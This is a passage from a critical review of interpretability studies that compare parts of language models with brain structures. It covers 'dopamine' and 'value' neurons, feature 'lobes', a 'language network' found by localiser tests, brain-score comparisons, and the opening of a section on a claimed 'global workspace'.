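The method for identifying dopamine neurons changed between versions of the paper. In the earlier version, the team looked at solutions that succeeded when the value probe had predicted failure, and at solutions that failed when it had predicted success. They normalised each coordinate's activation within a solution, smoothed it, and took its highest point in each unexpected success and its lowest point in each unexpected failure. The coordinate's "dopamine score" was the median high point minus the median low point. The first median also had to be positive and the second negative.

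Pure noise would meet both of this procedure's conditions, because any fluctuating series has a high point above its average and a low point below it. A coordinate that swung widely in every solution would score well even if its swings were unrelated to surprises. The team took the 50 highest-scoring coordinates in each layer, and the same rule would probably have produced 50 "dopamine neurons" per layer in a network with random weights. A better score would have compared the high points in unexpected successes with those in unexpected failures.

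The team illustrated the result with coordinate 1517 in layer 5. In one problem that the model seemed unlikely to solve, this coordinate spiked around the 200th token, where the model derived a key result. In another, it dipped between the 300th and 400th tokens, where the model made a mistake. The same coordinate was among the top 50 on a second set of maths problems. That is better evidence than two chosen examples, but a coordinate that simply swings widely would also rank in the top 50 on both sets.

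In the latest version, from November 2026, Xu and colleagues train a second probe to predict the TD error itself. They treat each paragraph of a solution as one step and average the normalised activations over it. This is an improvement because the probe has to match the errors step by step, so a coordinate no longer qualifies just by having a peak somewhere.

The predicted errors match the actual ones only weakly, though. Their rank correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, averaged 0.28 across all layers of one model for steps with a TD error larger than 0.3 in either direction. This accounts for about 8% of the variation in rank. Three other thresholds gave correlations between 0.15 and 0.27. Some layers may do considerably better than the average.

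### Zeroing the value neurons

To test the value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of coordinates in a single layer to zero and ran the model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left it at 74.6%. Factual recall barely changed, so the intervention had not simply destroyed the model.

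When the team zeroed these coordinates in layer 5, accuracy on maths problems fell to 1.2%, so the coordinates clearly matter for solving them. It is less clear that they matter because they carry value. A student who couldn't tell whether a solution was going well could still do much of the arithmetic, so the coordinates probably do something more basic as well.

The factual recall test doesn't rule this out, because factual answers are usually short and maths solutions are long. If zeroing the coordinates gave each token a 0.5% chance of ruining the answer, a five-token answer would still be unaffected about 98% of the time, but a 300-token solution only about 22%. A fairer control would be a long task with no reward to predict, such as copying a long passage.

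Another possible explanation is that some of the selected coordinates are unusually large. Before a transformer layer uses the residual stream, it rescales the vector to a standard size. Suppose one coordinate is 300 and the other 3,583 are each about 1. The root-mean-square size of the vector is

√((300² + 3,583)/3,584) ≈ 5.1.

If a researcher sets the large coordinate to zero, the divisor used in rescaling falls to about 1, so every other coordinate ends up about five times larger than before. The model could then fail because its layers receive inputs on the wrong scale, regardless of what information the large coordinate carried. Zeroing random coordinates is a poor control for this because a random choice will usually miss the few very large ones.

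Xu and colleagues partly address this problem by zeroing several known kinds of outlier in layer 2. Zeroing coordinates with "massive activations" left accuracy at 76.0%, zeroing "rogue dimensions" lowered it to 65.8%, and zeroing the value neurons lowered it to 37.0%. These outliers therefore don't explain most of the damage in layer 2. But zeroing the value neurons did the least harm in that layer, and a coordinate that is ordinary in layer 2 may be enormous by layer 5. The same controls would be more informative in layer 5.

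In the earlier version of the paper, the team also trained a second value probe on the final reward alone, without TD errors. Zeroing the top 1% of its coordinates reduced accuracy only to 66.4%. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that TD training finds the more important neurons. But both probes were trained to predict whether the model would succeed. If losing that information caused the damage, the two interventions should do similar harm, unless the second probe was much worse at finding it.

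In the limitations section, the team writes that the interventions "offer preliminary insights" and lists probe stability and large activations as possible confounds. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but don't describe its results. Yet in the conclusion they write that the interventions "confirm that value neurons are specifically tied to reward signals". The limitations section is more accurate. The word "specifically" is particularly hard to justify, since the experiments show damage to reasoning but don't isolate the loss of a reward signal as the cause.

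### How well do value neurons predict success?

Xu and colleagues also used the value neurons to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer correctly. They tested four small models on MATH500 and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on the whole residual stream and 0.52 for asking the model to state its confidence.

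Question length gave an AUC of 0.62, which is impressive for a method that uses neither the model's internals nor the question's meaning. In the smallest Qwen model, question length beat the value neurons on both sets of questions, 0.77 to 0.71 on MATH500 and 0.65 to 0.63 on ARC. The comparison also favored the value neurons, because the team reported the neurons' AUC at the best pruning ratio, while question length has no setting to tune.

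The value neurons may therefore partly encode question length, or something correlated with it, such as the type of problem. This is quite plausible because the team averaged these results over layers 2 to 4, where the model has done relatively little processing. They could check by testing the probe on questions of equal length, or by measuring how much the probe improves a prediction that already uses length and topic.

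The signal gets stronger once the model has finished its solution. At the last token of the response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 on another set of maths problems. One would expect this of an estimate of success, because the finished solution contains much more evidence.

### What the team tested on dopamine neurons

The title and abstract treat the two kinds of neuron as parts of one subsystem, but the evidence for them is very uneven:

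| Test | Value neurons | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the quantity in question | Average AUC of 0.67 for success, before the answer begins | Average rank correlation of 0.28 with TD errors, in one model |
| Setting them to zero | MATH500 accuracy falls from 75.2% to 20.3% | No experiment reported |
| Practical use | Estimating confidence | Choosing between candidate steps |
| Using a probe trained on MATH500 for GSM8K, a set of easier problems | AUC of 0.69, against 0.66 for question length | Accuracy of 94.4%, against 90.7% without the probe |

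The practical test of the dopamine probe was a guided search. After each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next paragraph, and the search program kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. This raised accuracy on a held-out part of MATH500 from 72.2% to 77.8%. Choosing among the four at random gave no improvement, and a method that compares the model's word probabilities before and after reinforcement learning reached 75.0%.

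The probe's output is evidently useful, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. If the held-out part was the 20% of MATH500 that the team set aside when training the value probe, it contained 100 problems, and the improvement is five or six problems. Generating four candidates for every paragraph also takes about four times as much computation. A good comparison would use the same amount of computation to generate four complete solutions and take the most common answer.

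Guided search shows that a program outside the model can use the information. Testing whether the model itself uses it would require altering the dopamine neurons. The closest experiment in the paper altered value neurons instead. In a 14-billion-weight model, Xu and colleagues found that zeroing the top 20% of value coordinates in earlier layers moved the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1517 in layer 5, whereas zeroing a random 20% changed little.

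They conclude that the two kinds of neuron are closely related. But zeroing 1% had already ruined the smaller model's maths, and 20% is about a thousand coordinates. Zeroing that many would probably disturb many coordinates in the later layers, whatever they encode. To show a special connection, the team would have to compare coordinate 1517 with other coordinates in layer 5 that fluctuate just as much.

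### Dopamine in the brain

The name "dopamine neuron" suggests more than a correlation with prediction errors. In the classic experiments, described by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, researchers recorded dopamine cells in monkeys that saw a light before getting a bit of juice. At first the cells responded only to the juice, but after training they responded to the light instead. Their activity dipped when no juice followed the light.

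In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matches the TD error. A trained monkey expects no juice until the light comes on. The light raises the value from 0 to about 1, so the error at that moment is about +1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1 = 0, because the monkey already expected it. If the juice does not arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

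The theory also gives the error a job. Suppose an animal's brain estimates value by adding up its current inputs *x*, each with a weight *w*. After each step, it changes every weight by

Δ*w* = *αδx*,

where *α* is a learning rate. If *α* is 0.1 and a light at first has a weight of 0, one unexpected reward of 1 raises the weight to 0.1. The next error is only 0.9, so the weight rises to 0.19, and after 20 rewards it is about 0.88. In the brain, the weights correspond to the strengths of synapses, the connections between cells. Dopamine neurons send their signal to large areas at once, and the dopamine helps to strengthen or weaken the synapses that were recently active.

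To test this, researchers have to produce the signal artificially and see what the animal learns. Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues did so in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013), using optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light. Rats first learned that a tone meant sugar water. The researchers then presented the tone together with a light, followed by the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about the light, because the tone already predicts the reward. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats learned about the light too, as they would have if the reward had been a surprise.

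In a more recent experiment, described by Mesa (2026) in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, researchers stimulated dopamine axons in mice instead of rewarding them with water. Mesa reports that the results support the prediction-error theory, but notes that the theory has come under scrutiny in recent years. Dopamine activity varies between brain regions, and some of it relates to the start and speed of movements. There is also evidence that dopamine helps animals learn about features of a reward that don't affect its value, such as which of two equally good flavours it has.

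Some neuroscientists propose a different role for the signal. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine helps animals work backwards from a meaningful event to its likely causes. Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman argued in 2023 that it adjusts how fast an animal learns from its actions, which would make it closer to the learning rate *α* than to the prediction error *δ*. In experiments led by Weixing Pan, stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of a reward could be enough to make animals seek the reward, but stimulating them in place of a cue was not enough. This fits better with a signal that drives learning than with one that directly prompts an action.

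These disputes make the analogy harder to assess, because anything compared with dopamine neurons is partly being compared with a theory about them. But dopamine still plays a part in learning in most of the rival accounts.

### Encoding an error and learning from it

The role claim is that the model's dopamine neurons do the job of dopamine neurons in the brain. Xu and colleagues make a narrower claim in an appendix, where they write that the names describe analogies in "computational role", namely predicting value and prediction errors, and guide future work "without establishing a biological correspondence". Their statement is careful, but they count predicting an error as the whole role, which in the brain also includes the error's effects.

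A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers a question. If a step in a solution goes better than expected, nothing in the network strengthens the connections that produced the step. This is an important difference from the brain, because changing connections is central to the theory that made dopamine neurons famous. So far, the evidence shows that the model's dopamine neurons register how a step compares with expectations, but not that they change anything in response.

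During reinforcement learning, the training program computes an error, usually by comparing the reward with the average reward for several attempts at the same problem or with the prediction of a separate network. It uses this error to adjust weights throughout the model. If anything in the process resembles the broadcast of dopamine, it is this error rather than an activation in the residual stream.

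A model can also learn from earlier text in its prompt, without changing its weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied this in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model three tasks in which it had to learn from rewards described in the text. They used SAEs to find features that tracked TD errors, and intervening on those features indicated that the model used them to estimate how good each action was. This is closer to the role of dopamine than anything in Xu and colleagues' experiments, because the error contributed to what the model learned during the task. In their title, they call the finding "temporal difference learning" and don't refer to brain cells.

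The dopamine comparison holds only for the quantity involved and, in one respect, for how it could travel. Every later layer can read the residual stream, so a signal there is widely available, much as dopamine reaches many cells at once, though this is true of everything in the residual stream.

The brain term also contributed little to the experiments. Xu and colleagues say they averaged activations over paragraphs because neuroscientists measure dopamine responses as average firing rates over a period of time. They might have done the same without the comparison to dopamine, since a paragraph is a natural step in a solution. TD errors have been part of reinforcement learning since the 1980s, so an AI researcher could have looked for them without knowing about dopamine neurons.

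"TD-error coordinates" would be an accurate name for "dopamine neurons" in writing for specialists, and "progress coordinates" would be adequate for other readers. "Value neurons" needs less correction because "value" is the standard technical term. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a similar quantity in plain words, as whether a model is "on the right track". It identifies a direction in the residual stream of Qwen3-8B that separates text before and after the model satisfies a criterion, with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria not used to find it. The direction changes sharply after layer 13, which suggests that the representation emerges in the middle of the network. Xu and colleagues found most of their value neurons' effects in layers 2 to 5. The two studies don't conflict, since they used different models and tasks, but the difference in layers is another reason to check whether the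 early coordinates encode something simpler than value.

An experiment could still support the stronger reading. The easiest first test is whether the model uses the signal at all. When a model makes a mistake and its dopamine coordinates dip, researchers could hold those coordinates at their normal level. If the model relies on the dip, it should go back and correct itself less often. Holding random coordinates of similar size steady should not have this effect. A positive result would show that the signal guides the model's next steps, but not that the model learns from it.

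To test learning, researchers could adapt Steinberg and colleagues' experiment to a game described in a prompt. A model would first see that pressing a blue button earns one point, and then that pressing a blue and a red button together also earns one point. If the model responds to surprises as animals do, it should conclude little about the red button, and the researchers would have to confirm this first. They would then repeat the game and raise the dopamine coordinates when the point for both buttons arrives. If these coordinates affect learning in the model as dopamine does in rats, the model should now choose the red button more often when the blue one is missing. Raising the value coordinates or random ones by the same amount should not have this effect. This result would be good evidence for the name, because the plain description, that the coordinates correlate with progress, gives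 no reason to expect it.

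## "Lobes" and a "language network"

When researchers name part of a language model after a brain region, readers usually assume that its components belong together and do a job that other components don't. Two papers use such names, "lobes" and "language network", with very different amounts of evidence.

### How features form "lobes"

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied about 16,000 SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. (This is a different team from the one that compared induction heads with human recall.) They report that features related to maths and code form a "lobe". Their analysis had four steps:

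1. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks per document, and recorded which features were active in each block.
2. For every pair of features, they measured how strongly the two tended to be active in the same blocks.
3. A clustering program used these measurements to divide the features into groups, which the team calls lobes. The program had no information about the features' directions.
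4. They tested whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions in the residual stream.

For step 2, the team mainly used the phi coefficient,

*φ* = (*m*₁₁*m*₀₀ − *m*₁₀*m*₀₁)/√(*a* × *a*′ × *b* × *b*′).

Here *m*₁₁ is the number of blocks where both features are active, *m*₀₀ the number where neither is, and *m*₁₀ and *m*₀₁ the numbers where only one is. The first feature is active in *a* blocks and inactive in *a*′, and *b* and *b*′ are the same counts for the second. Suppose that in 1,000 blocks, a feature for Python imports and a feature for square brackets are each active in 100, and both are active in 60. Then *φ* = (60 × 860 − 40 × 40)/90,000 ≈ 0.56. If the features were unrelated, they would share about 10 blocks, and *φ* would be about zero.

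When the team set the number of lobes to two, one was mostly active on code and maths, and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one part for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. The team preferred phi to four other measures because it gave the best match between lobes and directions. That choice favours a positive result, but the code-and-maths group appeared with all five measures.

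### 954 standard deviations

The team tested the match in two ways. In the first, they clustered the features again, this time by direction, and compared the two sets of groups. Their measure of agreement, adjusted mutual information, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels, which rejects the null hypothesis that a feature's lobe is unrelated to its group by direction.

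In the second test, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, then tested it on features left out of training. It outperformed classifiers trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations. This rejects the null hypothesis that the directions contain no information about the lobes.

A result can be 954 standard deviations above chance and still be a small effect. In the team's plot, the agreement is only about 0.06 or 0.07. If it was 0.065, the standard deviation of the shuffled values was about 0.065/954 ≈ 0.00007. They varied so little because shuffling thousands of labels leaves almost exactly zero agreement every time. With twice as many features and the same agreement, the result would be nearly 2,000 standard deviations. The classifier's accuracy of roughly 80% is easier to interpret, since guessing would give 50%.

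So features that occur together tend to point in similar directions. But the tests would also reject both null hypotheses if features changed gradually from code to prose, with no boundary between them. The clustering program returns however many groups the analyst requests, so it can't show that the model has two lobes rather than some other number. The paper's pictures seem to show separate lobes, but they were made with t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can distort the distances between groups.

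### Is "lobe" the right word?

The lobes of the brain are large anatomical divisions, each with many functions. Li and colleagues give Broca's area, the auditory cortex and the amygdala as examples of functional groups in the brain, but each of these is a smaller structure inside a lobe. "Region" would have been a better word for their comparison.

Even "region" would imply that the features in a lobe share a function, but the team measured only whether features occur in the same text. A feature for closing brackets and a feature for programmers' comments could end up in the same lobe because source files contain both, although the two affect the output in quite different ways. To find what each lobe specialises in, the team checked which kinds of document activate it most. But they had formed the lobes from documents in the same collection, so it isn't surprising that the lobes correspond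 to kinds of document.

Closeness in a transformer also differs from closeness in a brain, because it means a small angle between two directions. Neighbouring patches of brain tissue can communicate through short fibres, and a single stroke can damage both. A transformer layer can read any direction in the residual stream, so placing related features close together saves no wiring. The main effect of a small angle is that a component that reads one feature also picks up some of the other. Angles do have one advantage over the single coordinates that some researchers call neurons, which is that they stay the same when the residual stream is rotated.

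There is a simpler explanation for the overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages. When the networks had to fit 10,000 words into as few as 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when the team added weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights.

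The clusters form because overlap between the directions for words that occur together can help the network reconstruct them. Suppose compression leaves the network with only 0.7 of the signal for "Christmas". If the passage also contains "December", and the two directions overlap by 0.3, then "December" supplies the missing 0.3. The overlap causes an error when "December" appears alone, but it still reduces error overall if the words usually occur together. These networks only compress and reconstruct lists of words, so clusters like Li and colleagues' can form without any division of labour. Prieto and colleagues did not show that Gemma's clusters have the same cause, but researchers would have to rule out this explanation before treating the clusters as evidence of specialised regions.

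The SAE can also contribute to how close the features are. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in an SAE with one million features became eleven more specific features in one with 34 million. These features were close in direction and related in meaning. Some of the structure in a map of features may therefore depend on how finely the SAE divides a topic. Li and colleagues did not try a model with random weights either, although SAEs can find interpretable features in such models too.

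They also did not ablate a lobe. Removing the code lobe to see if the model gets worse at code would not be very informative, since features that are mostly active on code can hardly matter much elsewhere. A better experiment would remove two groups of features that occur together equally often, one with similar directions and one with scattered directions, and compare the effects. If the effects were the same, the spatial arrangement that suggested the word "lobe" would make no difference to how the model works.

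### "Playful" analogies

Li and colleagues describe structure at three scales, which they call "atomic", "brain" and "galaxy". In the first version of the paper, they wrote that the cloud of features is slightly wider along some axes, "akin to a human brain". In the 2025 journal version, they leave out that comparison and describe the analogies as "playful" and "not meant to be precise".

This is easy to accept for the galaxies, since nobody will take the word literally. But many readers already think of a neural network as a kind of brain, and nothing in the abstract indicates that the comparison is playful. Both versions describe "a 'lobe' akin to functional lobes seen in neural fMRI images", which compares the finding with evidence from brain scans. (fMRI, the main type of scan in such studies, finds active regions and networks, not lobes.) The disclaimer explains fairly well what the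 team meant, but the team should have changed the abstract too.

The team had some reason to borrow a word. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, written the same year, says the field lacks good concepts for this kind of structure. *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses "neighborhoods", which describes features that are close in direction without suggesting what they do. "Features for maths and code tend to point in similar directions" would also have been accurate and would have led to the same experiments.

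### A localiser for language models

The human language network is a better analogy for a functional group than any lobe is, partly because it spans two lobes. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, describe it as a set of frontal and temporal areas, usually in the left hemisphere. These areas are strongly interconnected, handle both speech and writing, and respond selectively to language. Damage to them impairs language.

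Neuroscientists find the language network in each person with a test called a localiser. The person reads sentences and strings of invented words in a scanner, and the researchers select the places in the brain that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues gave the same test to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve invented words such as "ot momp vo detlerence". Their units are the residual-stream coordinates after each layer, recorded at the last token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, which makes 131,072 units.

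For each unit, they compared its mean activation for sentences (*S*) with its mean for nonwords (*N*), using Welch's *t*:

*t* = (*x̄*_S − *x̄*_N)/√(*s*²_S/*n*_S + *s*²_N/*n*_N)

If a unit averages 0.8 for sentences and 0.5 for nonwords, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, then *t* = 0.3/√(0.25/240 + 0.25/240) ≈ 6.6. The team ranked all units by *t* and called the top 1% the model's language network.

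Like the first method for finding "dopamine neurons", this rule would select units in any model, so the evidence has to come from how those units respond to new material. Like the human network, they responded most to sentences and least to scrambled nonwords, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences. Random units did not show this pattern.

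The sentence and nonword inputs were not perfectly matched. The team cut every input off at 12 tokens, and a tokeniser usually breaks a nonword into several pieces, so the models would have processed nearly complete sentences but only the first few nonwords.

### What happens without the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the units in ten models and measured performance on three collections of language tests. For comparison, they ablated equal numbers of random units, drawn three times from the rest of the model. These are the average scores, in per cent:

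| | Intact | 0.125% language units removed | 0.125% random units removed | 1% language units removed | 1% random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Average of all ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

In Gemma-2B, removing 0.125% of units, or 46 units, reduced the model's score on one grammar test from 81% to 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was smaller in some models, but when 1% of units were removed, removing language units lowered scores far more than removing random ones in all ten models.

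The damage went well beyond grammar. Without its language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". People who lose much of their language after a stroke can often still do arithmetic and work out what someone else believes. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that "this dissociation is not evident in LLMs", because a model that can't understand sentences can't do any task that comes in words. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a language network from a set of units that the whole model depends on.

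A few unusually large coordinates could produce the same result, as they might have done with "value neurons". Each coordinate runs through every layer, so the localiser can select the same one many times, while random draws would usually miss it. Removing a random 1% of units lowered Gemma-2B's score by nine points and most other models' scores by two or fewer, which suggests that single draws matter a lot. A fairer control would use coordinates of similar size from the same layers.

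The team adapted two other localisers from neuroscience. One compares hard and easy arithmetic to find the brain's "multiple demand" network, which is active in many kinds of difficult task. The other compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find the network for theory of mind, or reasoning about what others think. By the team's count, only three of ten models showed specialisation for multiple demand and four for theory of mind. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 82% to 77%, while removing random units lowered it to 47%. The paper reports these mixed results in its abstract.

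### The missing dissociation

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) later found the dissociation by a different method in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They estimated the importance of each neuron (feedforward unit) by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by how strongly that activation affects the choice of answer.

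They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other prompt in the pair, and measured the effect on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not. Replacing the activations of neurons selected for one language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks from other domains by less than 0.5%. In examples of the models' writing, removing language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the reasoning mostly intact. Removing neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

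A neuron that helps the model read "86 + 15" will probably have the same activation for "86 + 16", so swapping the two values changes nothing, however important the neuron is. Setting the neuron to zero or to its average does remove its contribution, and Han and colleagues got similar results when they did this. The paired prompts alone therefore don't seem to explain the result, but they do affect which neurons Han and colleagues selected. Their method gives a score near zero to any neuron that responds the same way to both prompts, so it misses much of what the tasks share, and the 3% average overlap they report between domains is probably too low.

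These results make "language network" a more reasonable name for something in large models, though not necessarily for the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues found, because the two teams studied different kinds of unit and selected them differently.

| Property of the human language network | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Responds more to sentences than to nonwords | Found in the localised units, including on new sentences |
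| Responds weakly to arithmetic and code | Found in the localised units |
| Damage impairs language | Found by both teams |
| Damage can leave reasoning intact | Not found with the localised units, but found by Han and colleagues with feedforward neurons |
| Works for both speech and writing | Not tested, since the models process only text |
| Its areas are strongly interconnected | Not tested by either team |
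| Occupies particular areas of the brain | No clear counterpart, since Han and colleagues found neurons for different domains mixed together in the same layers |

The term "language network", unlike "lobe", led researchers to run tests that the brain comparison could have failed, and it failed one of them. If the units had been called "sentence-selective units", no one would have had a reason to check whether the model could still reason without them.

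Han and colleagues also suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems. They compare their result with convergent evolution, such as bats and birds developing wings independently. But language models don't develop independently of people, because they learn from text that people wrote. Some of the separation between grammar, arithmetic and social reasoning may come from how people write about them. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else. That suggests the finer divisions depend on a model's ability, but it doesn't show that they arose independently of human brains.

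Publicity for the 2025 paper included fewer caveats. An article on the website of EPFL (2025), the Swiss university where much of the work took place, quotes one of the senior researchers describing the control as "random word lists", although it was actually strings of nonwords. GGBA's *EPFL researchers uncover “language neurons” in AI that echo the human brain* (2025), from a Swiss investment agency, describes the residual-stream coordinates as neurons that "mirror the brain's language network".

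### Predicting brain recordings

AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared their units with brain recordings of people reading. They fitted a regression to predict activity in the human language network from a model's activations, then measured how well the predictions correlated with the recorded activity for sentences not used in the fitting. Researchers often call this correlation a brain score.

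The language units predicted brain recordings better than random units only in small sets. Their advantage was significant on both datasets when the sets held 0.03% of a model's units, but on neither when they held 1%. Removing the 1% sets did the most damage to the model, so at that size, the units' importance to the model made no detectable difference to how well they predicted the brain.

A regression can succeed using any information that the model and the brain both respond to, even if it is quite simple. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that information about word position is key to the correlations, especially in models that process text from left to right, as chatbots do. A brain and a model can both track position in a sentence using different mechanisms.

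*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tests two possible explanations for why some layers of a model predict brain activity better than others: how they predict the next word and how far they compress information. The match between models and brains held up across languages, but neither explanation accounted for the differences between layers. A reliable correlation can therefore leave open which computation, if any, the two systems share.

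Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that prediction scores are not enough and sets a much higher standard. A model's features must predict recordings better than several severe controls. One control shifts the features in time so they no longer line up with the words. Another replaces them with random numbers that change equally slowly, since any two slowly changing signals can correlate by chance. The features must also reproduce the pattern of relations among brain areas, lose the expected predictions when researchers remove a particular kind of information, and come reasonably close to how well one brain recording matches another. The features beat a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons but never beat the best severe control. None of the 146 final cases passed.

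Jia shows that the test can give a positive result. Artificial data with a planted signal passed every stage, and in one dataset, repeated recordings of brains passed the comparison of relations. But in another dataset, comparisons between different people's brains also failed that stage, so we can conclude little from a language model's failure there. The raw correlation was positive in only 35 of the 414 comparisons, so the features mostly didn't predict the recordings. The largest model had 1.7 billion weights. Jia's results are a good argument for stricter controls, but they don't explain away the stronger predictions that other teams have reported.

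### The heads most like human data

A more direct approach is to find the parts of a model that most resemble brain activity during a task, remove them, and see whether the model can still do the task. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues did this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (2026), using pattern-completion puzzles. One puzzle is "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", and the answer is "risk". People solved similar puzzles made of icons while the researchers recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG).

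The puzzles used eight patterns. For each pair of patterns, the researchers measured how much people's brain responses differed and how much each attention head's output differed. A head's brain score is the correlation between these two sets of differences. The researchers also measured how much each head contributes to the right answer, by copying its output into a prompt with a scrambled pattern and checking whether the right answer became more likely.

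Across 17 models, the two scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017. The researchers then removed heads in order of each score and compared the damage with removing the same number of random heads:

| Heads removed first | Largest loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Those that contribute most to the right answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
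| Those that best represent the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Those most like the human recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Some of the most brain-like heads attend to the odd one out, such as "risk" in the example. Heads that do this attend to the same items that people look at, but removing them usually lowered accuracy on the puzzle less than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5% without 800 of them, and to below 50% without 800 random heads.

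The paper's subtitle says that the most brain-like attention heads are "not the ones that compute". This is slightly too strong, because removing them did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. The human data is also limited. Eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and a noisy brain score will correlate weakly with anything. The EEG signal is timed to when a person's eyes land on an icon, so it may reflect seeing the icons more than solving the puzzle. Pinier and colleagues conclude that the resemblance mostly concerns how a model reads the sequence.

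### The case for comparing models with brains

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, treat a high brain score as evidence that a model represents some of the distinctions that matter when people process language. They accept that a claim about mechanism needs further evidence from behaviour, timing, interventions and biology. On this view, defenders of these comparisons can use brain scores to decide where to look without claiming that a high score proves a shared mechanism.

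Several findings suggest that brain scores reflect more than word position or slow drift. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through training and found that brain scores tracked knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than the ability to use language for things like reasoning. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the order in which brain responses unfold over time. This correspondence grew with model size and the length of the text the model received, and word predictability alone did not explain it.

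*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) tested more specific predictions, which are harder to satisfy by chance. It used earlier brain research to predict which regions would match which kinds of SAE feature, such as features for emotion or space. Seven of the 25 combinations of region and feature type were significant, and the pattern agreed well with the predictions (a rank correlation of 0.72). But the individual correlations were only about 0.12 to 0.14, so each kind of feature accounted for no more than 2% of the variation in a region's activity.

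Brain scores also have practical uses that don't depend on a shared mechanism. In 2024, Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose sentences that would strongly activate or suppress the human language network, and the sentences had those effects in new people. Some evidence also suggests that resembling the brain helps models perform. Pinier and colleagues cite work by Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva in which training a model to be less like the brain made it worse at other tasks.

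Researchers could adapt Pinier and colleagues' experiment to the localised language units. They could divide the units into those that predict brain recordings well and those that predict them badly, keeping the two groups equally selective for sentences and similar in size and layer, and then ablate each group. If ablating the units that predict brain recordings well did more damage to the model's language performance, the brain scores would provide information about the model beyond the localiser's comparison of sentences and nonwords. If the damage was the same, they would add nothing to that comparison.

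## A "global workspace"

Most brain terms for parts of a language model refer to one kind of cell or one region. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), a team at Anthropic, make a much broader comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to a prominent theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared system in the brain. The team argues that Claude models contain something that functions like this system, but takes no position on whether a model experiences anything.

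### The theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. In his account, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely independently on tasks such as vision, language and movement. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that makes it available to all of them. A driver who consciously sees a red light can brake, mention the light to a passenger and remember it later, because the information reaches the systems for movement, speech and memory.

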